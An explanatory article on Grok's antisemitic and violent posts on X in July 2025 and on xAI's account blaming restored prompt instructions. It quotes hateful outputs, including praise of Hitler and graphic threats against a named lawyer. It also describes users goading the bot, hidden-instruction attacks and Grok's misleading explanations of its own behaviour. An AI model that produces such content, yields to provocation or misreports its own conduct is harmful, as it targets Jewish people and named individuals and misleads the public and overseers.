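# Grok's extremist posts of July 2025 and xAI's apology

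## What is Grok, and how does it come to post on X?

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that the American company xAI operates on the social network X, posted public replies that praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims. xAI owned X, and the replies appeared under Grok's official account. Four days earlier, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had announced that Grok was much improved. In a statement on 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed the wording of Grok's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the statement on his weblog the same day.

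### xAI and the "truth-seeking" chatbot

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a team of eleven researchers, and the company released Grok that November. He wanted an alternative to chatbots he regarded as left-leaning, and his staff set out to remove "woke ideology" from Grok's answers, as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Musk described the goal as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors and an "Unhinged Mode" that xAI advertised as deliberately offensive, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

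Musk was not always pleased with the results. Grok told some users that Musk "spreads lies", and in June 2025 he accused it of "parroting legacy media". That month he asked X users to send in statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in training. Czopek found falsehoods among the contributions, such as the claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that exposure to second-hand smoke is not real.

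In March 2025 xAI bought the company behind X, so the same firm trained Grok, wrote its instructions and ran the network where it posted. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and xAI has operated as SpaceX Super Intelligence since October 2026.

### From a tag to a public post

Grok runs on a language model, a trained network that produces text. X's help page describes it as predicting "the most likely word or symbol to follow a given text sequence". The model produces an answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Much of the work of running such a bot is therefore assembling the text that comes before the answer.

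Since early March 2025, users have been able to get a public answer from Grok by tagging @grok in a post on X, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported at the launch. They mostly do this under someone else's post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from the first three months and found that 79.8% of the requests were made inside an existing thread. A typical request is "is this true?", which can't be understood without the post above it. The software around the model therefore sends it the earlier posts in the conversation, called the thread context, along with the request.

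The model may also request a search of public X posts and the web, and the software adds the results, a step called retrieval. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions from xAI that the user does not see, goes in front of everything else. The model then generates a reply, often under 450 characters long, and the software posts it from the @grok account. The median wait for a reply was 2.68 minutes in the spring of 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes the wait in early 2026 as typically a matter of seconds. At that speed, nobody at xAI can approve each reply before it is posted.

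Most of these replies get little attention. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes. But *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply in a collection of about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok. If the typical reply gets no likes, a small number of very popular replies must account for that average.

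Migliarini and colleagues found that users also ask Grok to settle arguments over elections, wars and vaccines, and in one thread to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence and credibility. Wack and Warren cite an earlier count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In their own sample from early 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Readers of a thread therefore usually get a short verdict from a well-known account, with little to check it against.

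Users can also chat with Grok privately, through an icon in the X app or on a separate website. In a private chat, one person writes the requests and is normally the only one who sees the answers. In a public thread, the input can include posts by strangers, some of them written to provoke, and everyone in the conversation can see the answer, including anyone it insults.

The private Grok chat and the bot that posts on X have separate system prompts, so a mistake in one can leave the other unaffected. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, reproduces the prompt for the Grok 4 chat. That prompt consists largely of product information, such as which apps carry which model, what a subscription includes, and where to send questions about prices.

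### Prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning

When a chatbot misbehaves, the cause may lie in its instructions, in the material it has retrieved or in the model itself. A little notation keeps these apart. At each step the model computes

P(next word | S, T, R, answer so far; W)

where S is the system prompt, T the thread together with the user's request, R the search results, and W the weights, the very many numbers that training has fixed inside the network.

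Editing the system prompt changes S but not W. An engineer can make the edit in minutes. It takes effect with the next reply that uses the new text and stops when the old text is restored. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes such a prompt as instructions that developers use to direct a chatbot's responses, though developers have less control than "direct" suggests. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. An added line changes the odds of many possible answers, including answers on subjects its writer never considered. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives the example of ChatGPT,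 which began flattering its users absurdly in April 2025, apparently in part because of subtle wording in its system prompt.

xAI's prompts have a further complication, in that the files are templates. A copy of the Grok 3 chat prompt that the Chinese technology writer 大林AI (2025) published in *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* shows the line about searching the web inside a condition, so that it appears only when search is on. The line about remembering past conversations has a condition of its own. Software fills in the template each time, and it decides which instructions the model actually receives. An error in that software can change the bot's behaviour even though nobody has touched the model or rewritten a single instruction.

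If the search brings up different posts, the same model with the same prompt may give a different answer. This can create a feedback loop on X, because Grok's own posts are public and a later search can find them. The Grok 4 chat prompt in *Don't Change My View* includes an instruction to reject "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" if they appear in search results, so xAI evidently regarded this as a real problem.

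Engineers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on selected examples of the behaviour they want, which changes W. This takes longer than editing a prompt because they have to gather the examples, run the training and test the result. The new tendencies stay in the model whatever prompt it later receives. To remove them, the company must go back to an earlier version of the model or train it again. According to X's help page, users' public posts and their exchanges with Grok may go to xAI for training and fine-tuning unless they opt out. Musk's appeal for "politically incorrect" facts also concerned training and did not directly concern the system prompt.

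An outsider cannot tell from a single bad reply whether S, R or W caused it, but xAI can in principle find out by rerunning the same request with one part changed. The public therefore depends heavily on the company's own explanations. By July 2025 xAI had already given two, both times blaming a change to the prompt.

### The February 2025 instruction

In February 2025, within a week of the release of Grok 3, some users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its "thought process". The display contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok's search could still find such sources, but this line in its prompt directed the model to leave them out of its answer. Users could not yet tag Grok in public posts, so the instruction applied to its chat service.

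Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its chief engineer, confirmed that the line was genuine. Nolan reported his explanation that an employee had added it thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He wrote that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

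There is no serious doubt that the instruction existed, since users had seen it and the company admitted it. We have only Babuschkin's word for who wrote it and why. His account is also an admission that one employee could change the live instructions of a widely used chatbot without anyone else reviewing the change. He argued that "the system is working as it should" because xAI did not hide its prompts and users had caught the problem. But they caught it only after it had gone live, and because they happened to ask the right question.

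### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 the @grok bot began inserting South African racial politics into answers about unrelated topics. A baseball podcast's account asked for the Baltimore shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics and received a reply about "white genocide", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). A question about the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary got a similar reply, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. "White genocide" refers to the claim, for which there is no evidence, that white farmers in South Africa are being killed in an organised campaign. Musk had promoted the idea, and the Trump administration had just resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States as refugees.

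Many of the replies did not endorse the claim, but the fault was clear because they raised the subject at all. The answer to the Scherzer question called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had dismissed it as "imagined".

The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement late on 15 May, which VentureBeat printed in full. The company said that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed the bot "to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said the change had circumvented its code review and violated its "internal policies and core values". xAI did not name who made the change or publish the text.

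Journalists tried to get the text of its instructions from Grok. Fortune (2025) asked it for an explanation and was told that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and *New York Times* columnist, obtained what purported to be the verbatim instruction, which told Grok to accept white genocide "as real", treat farm attacks as racially motivated, and acknowledge complexity. That wording would explain both the fixation and the hedging, but it is weak evidence. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* warned that the model might be producing the answer its questioner hoped for, and noted that in the conversation Grok also cited users' posts and press reports as proof of tampering. By then X was full of theories about the incident, which Grok could retrieve and repeat when asked about its own behavior.

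The same caution applies to the "rogue employee" in many retellings. The phrase came from the bot's own replies. In its statement, xAI only implied that an employee was responsible, by promising that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review.

On 15 May, the bot's reply to a question about the Holocaust also drew attention. It cited the figure of six million murdered Jews, then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", since numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It called the scale of the tragedy undeniable, but The Independent pointed out that the US State Department counts gross minimisation of the number of victims as Holocaust denial. The bot later attributed the reply to a "programming error" of 14 May, the date of the unauthorised change.

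xAI itself had not said whether the two were connected when The Decoder (2025) updated its coverage on 19 May. The dates leave room for doubt, because the South African replies had ceased the day before, although xAI never said exactly when it restored the old prompt. The ordinary prompt offers another possible cause. When xAI made it public that week, it contained the sentence "You are extremely skeptical", followed by a warning against blind deference. A model with that instruction could plausibly turn its scepticism on a settled historical fact without any tampering, though nobody outside the company was in a position to test this on the live system.

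### The published prompts

xAI's statement of 15 May made three promises. The company would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and it would set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. It would also publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

xAI published the prompts at once, for both the private chat and the @grok bot. This was unusually open for the industry. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, found that Anthropic also published the prompts of its main chat products, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their leading systems.

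The files on GitHub are copies, however, and the live service does not run from them. In July 2025 Willison criticised xAI for updating them by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt there automatically. Anyone using the files as evidence has to assume that xAI had posted the current version in full. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI then called itself, showed no update to the prompts since 18 November 2025. Willison (2026) had written in April that Anthropic was the only major laboratory still publishing the prompts of its chat systems.

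People were watching the files closely in the summer of 2025, though, and on 6 July they noticed a new instruction for Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

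## What did Grok post in July 2025, and how far did it spread?

On Friday, 4 July, two days before anyone spotted that instruction, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that people "should notice a difference" when they asked it questions. Users did notice a difference, but at first it looked like ordinary political bias.

### The holiday weekend

One user asked the @grok bot whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing. It replied that this would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. When the same user asked about Republicans, it answered that electing more of them was not inherently bad. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted the exchange and pointed out that the tilt need not have been deliberate, since the bot's search might have found one partisan source and the model might have relied on it too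 much. Complaints of a rightward tilt were still the story on the morning of Tuesday, 8 July, when Fortune published an article about them at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

By then the bot had also posted an antisemitic claim about Hollywood. The thread began with a popular post hinting that films become hard to enjoy "once you know". A user tagged Grok and asked, "once I know what?" Grok answered "pervasive ideological biases, propaganda, and subversive tropes in Hollywood", and gave anti-white stereotypes as an example. A second user asked if this was true, and Grok said yes. A third asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put these themes into films. Grok replied that "Jewish executives" still dominated the leadership of the major studios, and that critics saw their influence in the progressive content of films.

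The claim that Jews control Hollywood and use it to undermine the societies they live in is an old antisemitic trope. thezvi allowed that one could, with some effort, defend the reply as a report of what "critics" think, given to someone who had asked for it. The third user had mentioned both a "group" and the subversion, but Grok identified the group as Jews. It had answered differently only weeks earlier. In June, according to eWeek, Grok posted that many factors shape media content and that claims of "Jewish control" are antisemitic.

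Fast Company (2025) dates the first reply in the thread to Saturday, 5 July, and Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) dates the one about Jewish executives to Sunday, 6 July. MobileSyrup reproduced a later post in the thread, from 7 July, in which the bot noted the "heated debate" over its response and cited the film *Get Out* as further evidence of anti-white tropes.

### The floods and "Cindy Steinberg"

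Flash floods in Texas that weekend killed children at a Christian summer camp. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg then called the dead children "future fascists". It was a troll account set up to make people angry. Its pictures were stolen or AI-generated, according to thezvi, and it had little history apart from other provocations.

On 8 July a user showed Grok a TikTok screenshot of a woman in military fatigues and asked who she was. Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg and that she was "gleefully celebrating the tragic deaths of white kids". It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

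The woman whose face the bot attached to an invented person's remarks had nothing to do with the floods or the account. The screenshot came from a video about female soldiers, The Forward reported, and NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021. According to Israel National News, NBC News ran a reverse image search and could read the woman's name tag, which said "Nielsen".

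Grok used two antisemitic expressions, "every damn time" and "noticing". Neo-Nazis harass Jews online by posting "every damn time" when someone with a Jewish-sounding surname is in the news for something bad, to suggest that a Jew is always behind it. Because the accusation is unspoken, whoever posts the phrase can deny having made it. "Noticing" works in a similar way. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *When AI Echoes Hate* explains that it refers to people supposedly waking up to a Jewish conspiracy. When users asked Grok what it meant, it stated the accusation openly, writing that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism, especially the anti-white variety".

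Some users told Grok that it had the wrong woman and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. CBS News found that Grok posted several replies acknowledging the error but kept posting about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation.

The bot also replied to a post from the Steinberg account itself, jokingly rating the post's hatefulness "on a scale of bagel to full Shabbat". NBC reported, according to The Decoder, that Grok posted a rhyme listing Marx, Soros, Weinstein and others as "all part of the Jew". NDTV's *What Is MechaHitler?* quotes another reply that called Israel "that clingy ex still whining about the Holocaust". Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* mentions posts containing "Heil Hitler" and the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for the same words because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet.

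### Hitler and "MechaHitler"

Far-right users soon noticed. Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted that "incredible things are happening". In the comments, a user asked Grok to pick someone from 20th-century history who could best "deal with this problem".

Grok chose Adolf Hitler, "no question", and said he would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". The question had not mentioned Hitler or specified the problem. NPR took the problem to be Jewish people, while Grok's reply referred to "vile anti-white hate". The difference matters little, because "the pattern" referred to Grok's earlier claim about Jewish surnames among radicals.

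Another user asked why Hitler would be effective. Grok answered that Hitler would round people up, take away their rights and eliminate the threat "through camps and worse", and that this would work "because it's total", according to *The New York Times*, which Czopek quotes. The answer recommends the methods of the Holocaust, which goes well beyond naming a notorious figure in response to a leading question.

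When a user objected to the antisemitic posts, Grok answered that if calling out radicals made it "literally Hitler", then "pass the mustache". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's updated Grok chatbot promoted the Holocaust and praised Adolf Hitler* (2025) reports that a user asked how Hitler would handle America's current problems. Grok praised him profusely and said he would fix the economy by going after "rootless cosmopolitans", a Stalin-era code phrase for Jews. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), an article on a law journal's website, quotes another post of 8 July, in which Grok said that if it could worship a deity, it would choose "his Majesty Adolf Hitler".

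Wired reported that by Tuesday evening Grok was repeatedly calling itself "MechaHitler". The name comes from *Wolfenstein 3D*, a 1992 video game in which Hitler appears as a robotic villain, and it became an internet joke. Grok later described its use of the name as "pure satire".

At least one of the replies in which Grok called itself MechaHitler seems to have been an answer to a trick question, in which a user offered it "MechaHitler" or "Gigajew", though headlines suggest that it came up with the name on its own. Anna Salamon, whom thezvi quotes, thought that "proclaiming itself MechaHitler" was an unfair description. thezvi called it "a bit of a stretch, but only a bit", because Grok could have chosen the other name and it added boasts that nobody had asked for, such as that it was "engineered for maximum based output" ("based" is slang for defiantly unconcerned with what others think).

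### Insults and threats against named people

Other replies abused real people. In Polish, the bot called the prime minister, Donald Tusk, "a fucking traitor" who had sold the country to Germany and the EU. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, points out that the nationalist opposition party Law and Justice regularly accuses Tusk of serving German interests. The bot also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from that party. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* also mentions offensive posts about the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and the late Pope John Paul II. The replies look more like a bot giving each questioner the kind of abuse they wanted than one following a party line. Polskie Radio likewise describes the prompts as provocative. One user asked the bot to retell a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the 1980s as a gangster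 film, and the reply contained crude sexual insults to both Tusk and his wife.

Turkish authorities said Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. A court blocked access to some of its content, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025).

At users' request, Grok wrote graphic descriptions of the rape and murder of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political analyst who often argues with racists on X. It also gave instructions for picking the lock on his front door. The threat was plausible, since a gunman had killed the state legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home less than four weeks before, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025).

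Stancil publicly asked the bot why it would now write things that it "wouldn't dare" to write two days earlier. It answered that "Elon's recent tweaks dialed back the woke filters". The bot gave this explanation in several replies that day, and many people shared it as a confession, but it is no better as evidence than the bot's accounts of itself in May. Stancil's report that he saw the bot refuse such requests around 6 July is better evidence.

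### The evening of 8 July

xAI later said that it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and had begun to investigate at once, according to the statement that Willison quoted. The posts went on for hours after that. At around 6 p.m. Eastern time, by Czopek's account, a reply appeared that called the praise of Hitler "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. This too was text from the model, and no reason to believe that xAI had replaced one version with another.

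About an hour later, a notice that CBS News attributes to xAI appeared on the account. According to the notice, staff were working to remove "inappropriate posts" and the company had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Gizmodo added the notice to its article at 7:10 p.m. Eastern time.

NPR reported that the bot appeared to have stopped giving text answers "by Tuesday afternoon". For a while it replied only with images, then it stopped that too. NPR gave no time zone, but its account would be consistent with the others if it meant Pacific time, since 6 p.m. on the East Coast is 3 p.m. in California.

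### Provocation and missing context

Nearly everything known about the content of these posts comes from screenshots that users chose because they were shocking. thezvi agreed that the examples were "cherry picked and somewhat engineered" and said they should be, since this is how people find the worst a system will do. X users could try as many times as they liked. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading the bot into "recommending a second Holocaust", and users also asked for the replies about Stancil and the gangster story about Tusk.

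Users provoked Grok into abuse at other times too. Migliarini and colleagues ran their collection of Grok replies from March to October 2025 through software that scores toxicity, then read all 366 that it flagged. Toxic replies were rarely unprompted. Some users had told the bot to play a character, such as Snoop Dogg translating a post about floods in Nepal with added swearing. Others had been abusive, and the bot had copied their tone.

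The first reply about "Cindy Steinberg" doesn't fit either pattern, because a request to identify a woman in a picture doesn't call for a comment on Jewish surnames. Engadget also reports that the bot used the number 88 "without context or prompting". Provocation explains much of the volume of posts on 8 July and many of the most extreme ones, but on the available record it doesn't explain how the antisemitism began.

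That record has gaps. thezvi warned that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, such as text hidden in an image, which the model can read but a person looking at a screenshot cannot. So an innocent-looking question may have come with a hidden request for something vile. Screenshots could also be forged. The Ringer's *Elon Musk's Grok Has Lost Its Non-Sentient Mind* (2025) remarked that the real posts were so garish that readers could not tell them from Photoshopped ones.

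The main posts were not forged. The "pass the mustache" reply was still live on X when Wired published its article, and Notes from Poland embedded the gangster story directly from the @grok account. xAI never suggested that the posts were fake, and that evening it posted a notice about removing "recent posts made by Grok". Hidden instructions are harder to rule out in any single case, but they are unlikely to explain the whole episode, which involved many users in several languages within a day or so.

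The bot was still making some posts that were not far-right propaganda, such as the claim that President Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result. Salamon spent ten minutes scanning for bad posts and found some she disliked, but nothing as bad as the headline. The private Grok chat seems to have been unaffected. thezvi wrote at the time that "all reports" had only the public bot misbehaving.

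### How many posts there were

Nobody outside xAI appears to have counted the offensive replies. The closest thing to a figure comes from Stancil, who told the Star Tribune he had counted "hundreds" of violent replies about himself by the end of the day. He was an interested party and was then considering a lawsuit, but he was also best placed to see the replies, and he took screenshots.

The research collections can't fill the gap. The random sample of Grok replies that Bobek and colleagues drew ends on 28 May, six weeks too early. Migliarini and colleagues cover July, but they deliberately collected less that month and could not recover posts that X had already deleted. Software flagged 366 replies as toxic, 0.09% of the total, and classed none of them as an "identity attack", even though the period includes 8 July. The researchers call their toxicity rate a lower bound. The software may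 also miss posts that praise Hitler in polite language, since most of what it caught was swearing.

The Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, counted more than 44 million posts tagging Grok from early March to the week of the episode, and estimated that Grok replied to 40% of them. That would be over 17 million replies, or roughly 140,000 a day. At that rate, the hundreds of replies about Stancil were well under 1% of a day's output. Even if Grok had posted several thousand offensive replies on 8 July, most of its replies that day would still have been ordinary.

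### Reach

*Grok in the Wild*, a paper by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues for the 2026 International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), has the best measurements of how many people see a Grok reply. They collected 500 conversations a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025, sampling each hour in proportion to Grok's activity, for a total of 41,735 interactions. Because a new post has hardly any views, they tried to fetch each reply again 48 hours later to record its figures. They recovered 35,375 replies, or 85%.

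Half of those replies had 20 views or fewer, and the mean was 147. About three quarters had no likes and 95% had no reposts. The posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. Mei and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because the people who tag Grok have fewer followers than the original posters and typically reply almost eight hours later, when most readers have moved on.

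The study began five weeks after the July episode. By then xAI had moved to a newer model, Grok 4, and had opened the feature to all X users, so the numbers do not directly describe the posts of 8 July. But they are similar to the median of 44 views that Bobek and colleagues found in the spring. Since the results before and after the episode were similar, a typical offensive reply in July probably also reached a few dozen people.

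Some posts got far more views. Notes from Poland recorded over 880,000 for one post calling Tusk a traitor before it disappeared, which is 44,000 times the median in the ICWSM study. Another post about Tusk had more than 15,000. Such figures survive only where a journalist recorded them, because a post's view count disappears when the post is deleted. For the same reason, a study that fetched posts again after 48 hours would have missed much of what mattered in July. In the autumn, Mei and colleagues' spot checks suggested that Grok's replies usually disappeared along with the user's own post. But on 8 July, xAI itself was deleting Grok's most notorious replies.

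Views of the original posts also miss part of the audience, because screenshots spread rapidly after the posts were gone, as the Blue Square Alliance noted. When Stancil posted images of some of the replies about him and invited lawyers to get in touch, he gained over 27,000 likes in a day, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture. Many people therefore saw Grok's posts through someone condemning them. The Alliance analysed posts on X from 8 July onwards and found that the main reaction was disgust at first and fear by 10 July.

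Extremists were delighted by the posts. Torba called the antisemitic statements "glorious" and "true", according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, and later wrote of the "brief liberation of Grok". Stancil described a "feeding frenzy" in which each violent reply led users to ask for something worse. He told the Star Tribune that the bot disturbed him less than the people asking it how to break into his house.

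## What did xAI say had gone wrong?

xAI and Musk gave three accounts of the episode within four days: a short notice on 8 July, a remark by Musk on 9 July, and a long apology on 12 July. The notice mentioned training, and Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please. In the apology xAI blamed a software update and some old instructions, and said that the language model was not the cause.

### The notice of 8 July

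The notice appeared on the @grok account at about 7 p.m. Eastern time, according to Czopek. That was 4 p.m. in California, less than an hour after the time xAI later gave for switching the bot off. It said xAI knew about the posts and was removing them, then added: "xAI has taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X." The last sentence, as CBS News transcribed it, said that xAI was "training only truth-seeking" and that X's users helped it "update the model where training could be improved".

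The ban on hate speech sounds like a filter, software that checks finished answers and blocks offensive ones. A filter can keep offensive text off the site, but it does not stop the model from producing it. xAI did not say how the ban worked or when it took effect. thezvi thought the whole notice failed "on every possible level" and commented that "none of this works that way".

The sentence about training is harder to interpret. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* took it as an admission that Grok's training could be improved, but it may also have been a stock phrase written in a hurry. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement in the apology that the cause had nothing to do with the model.

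Staff almost certainly wrote the notice. It refers to Grok in the third person and is written on the company's behalf, and by xAI's timeline the bot was already off. But this wasn't obvious, because nobody signed the notice and the bot generates nearly everything on the @grok account, with what thezvi calls "notably rare exceptions". Only an hour earlier, the account had carried the bot's own disavowal of the Hitler posts. X and xAI did not answer NPR's questions, and xAI did not reply when Czopek asked what it was doing about hate speech.

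### Musk's remark of 9 July

Musk made the second statement under his own name, in reply to a user on X, so its source is not in doubt. "Grok was too compliant to user prompts," he wrote. "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." He added that xAI was dealing with it.

Musk did not mention an update or old instructions. Companies fine-tune their models to be helpful, but if they push a model too far in that direction, it becomes too compliant and will go along with almost anything. A badly written system prompt can have a similar effect, so his remark fits a fault in either the training or the prompt. He also put some of the responsibility on the users who manipulated the bot, and many of them had indeed been goading it.

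That same day Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a launch that xAI had planned before the scandal. The company explained what had gone wrong only after the launch.

### The apology of 12 July

xAI froze the public bot on Tuesday evening and turned it back on as it issued the apology, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, a CNN report. People could use the private chat throughout. Gold dates the apology to early Saturday, while Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) puts it late on Friday night. Time zones would account for the difference.

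The apology was a thread of posts, again on the @grok account. It began, "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced." "We" evidently meant people at xAI, since they described an investigation they had carried out, and CNN and Engadget both reported the thread as a statement from the company or its Grok team. However, Willison (2025) credited his quotation from it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler".

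The confusion got worse once the bot was running again and began giving its own version of events. When a user complained that xAI had lobotomised it, Grok replied, "Nah, we fixed a bug". In another reply it called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". The company and its chatbot were now both using "we" under the same name. The bot's replies, like its earlier accounts of itself, add nothing to the evidence.

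#### The update

According to xAI, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July with an update to "an upstream code path" for the @grok bot, which is software that runs before the model and assembles the text it will read. The update unintentionally added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. *groks instructies*, a page on a Dutch website, reproduces most of the thread, including the list of these instructions.

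xAI said that it disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. That makes sixteen hours and thirteen minutes, in line with the "16 hrs" given at the start of the thread. As its reason for the shutdown, the company cited "increased abusive usage of @grok". It also thanked users for helping to "identify the abuse of @grok functionality", in the words that The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) reproduces. So xAI accepted that its own update was the root cause, but it also described what users had done as abuse.

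#### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI called the update "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". In the notation used earlier, let D stand for the deprecated instructions that the update added to the system prompt, S. For sixteen hours the model then computed

P(next word | S + D, T, R, answer so far; W)

with the same trained weights, W, as before. On this account xAI did not need to retrain anything. It only had to take D out again.

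The claim means only that xAI had not altered the model that night. The model still wrote every post, and a different model might have refused the same requests even with D in place. xAI also said that no other service using its models was affected, which agrees with the reports thezvi had seen that the private Grok was behaving normally. That suggests a problem specific to the public bot. But the public bot differed from the private chat in several ways, including its prompt and the strangers' posts it read, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the problem.

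### The restored instructions

*groks instructies* lists eleven instructions. One told Grok that it was a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" and could make jokes when appropriate. Another told it that it was "extremely skeptical" and should not defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". Others were routine and told Grok to answer in the language of the post, leave out links and citations, avoid stating the obvious, and never promise actions such as changing a user's account.

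Some of the instructions should have made Grok more careful. It was supposed to hold to "truth-seeking and neutrality", and to say when it was guessing and give its reasons. It did not do this when it identified a stranger in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg". Grok was also instructed to mention any news, backstory or world event related to a post. This might help explain why a question about a woman in uniform led to a comment on the Texas floods, though xAI did not suggest this.

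To find out which of the lines had done the damage, xAI said, it ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a test in which engineers remove one part of a system and see what changes. Here they would give the bot the same threads and questions many times, each time with a different instruction missing, and compare the answers. xAI named three lines as responsible:

- "You tell it like it is", with the addition that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This line asked for bluntness, and it named a group of people whose feelings didn't matter.
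- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", followed by "Reflect that in your response". This asked the bot to match the way the people in the thread were talking.
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and don't repeat information that is already in the original post. This asked for lively replies that added something new.

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. The line about offending people is easy to confuse with one that users spotted on 6 July, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The line users spotted was in the prompt xAI had published, but the one in the apology was not in any published version, as Willison (2025) pointed out that day in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

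xAI described three effects but mostly did not say which line had caused which. The lines steered the bot to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" in order to be engaging, so that some requests could draw out "unethical or controversial opinions". They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, "including any hate speech". Finally, xAI said that an instruction to "follow the tone and context" made Grok put agreement with the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. No instruction in the list has quite that wording, but xAI must have meant the line about tone.

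### How matching the tone can escalate

Suppose, for example, that people in a town are arguing on X about litter in the park. The first post says dog owners are ruining the place. The second says they are all the same and think they own the park. A third person tags Grok and asks who is leaving all this rubbish.

Under ordinary instructions, Grok might answer that nothing in the thread shows who left the litter and that the town hadn't emptied the bins for a week. That reply is a little dull and doesn't take sides.

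Adding the three lines changes which answer fits. The thread is a scornful complaint about dog owners, so a reply that reflects its tone and context will be scornful about dog owners. The remark about the bins is now a poor answer because it is neither engaging nor in the spirit of the conversation. Grok might instead write, "Dog owners, who else? Funny how it's always the same people." This reply repeats the thread's accusation as an answer, though Grok has no new information about the litter.

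On X this reply then becomes part of the thread. Suppose that a fourth person asks what the town should do about them. The software gives the model the earlier posts again, now with Grok's own answer among them:

new thread = old thread + Grok's reply + next request

The question and the bot's last reply both treat dog owners as guilty. To match the tone, Grok has to be at least as hostile as before. It is also not supposed to repeat what is in the original post, and one easy way to add something new to a complaint is to go further, so it proposes banning dog owners from the park. The next user then asks a question in a thread that already includes that proposal.

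The same loop can calm a thread down. If Grok's first answer had been about the bins, the fourth person's question would have followed a sensible reply that didn't support the accusation, and the model would have had that reply to be consistent with. On xAI's account, the three lines change the direction in which each reply pushes the next.

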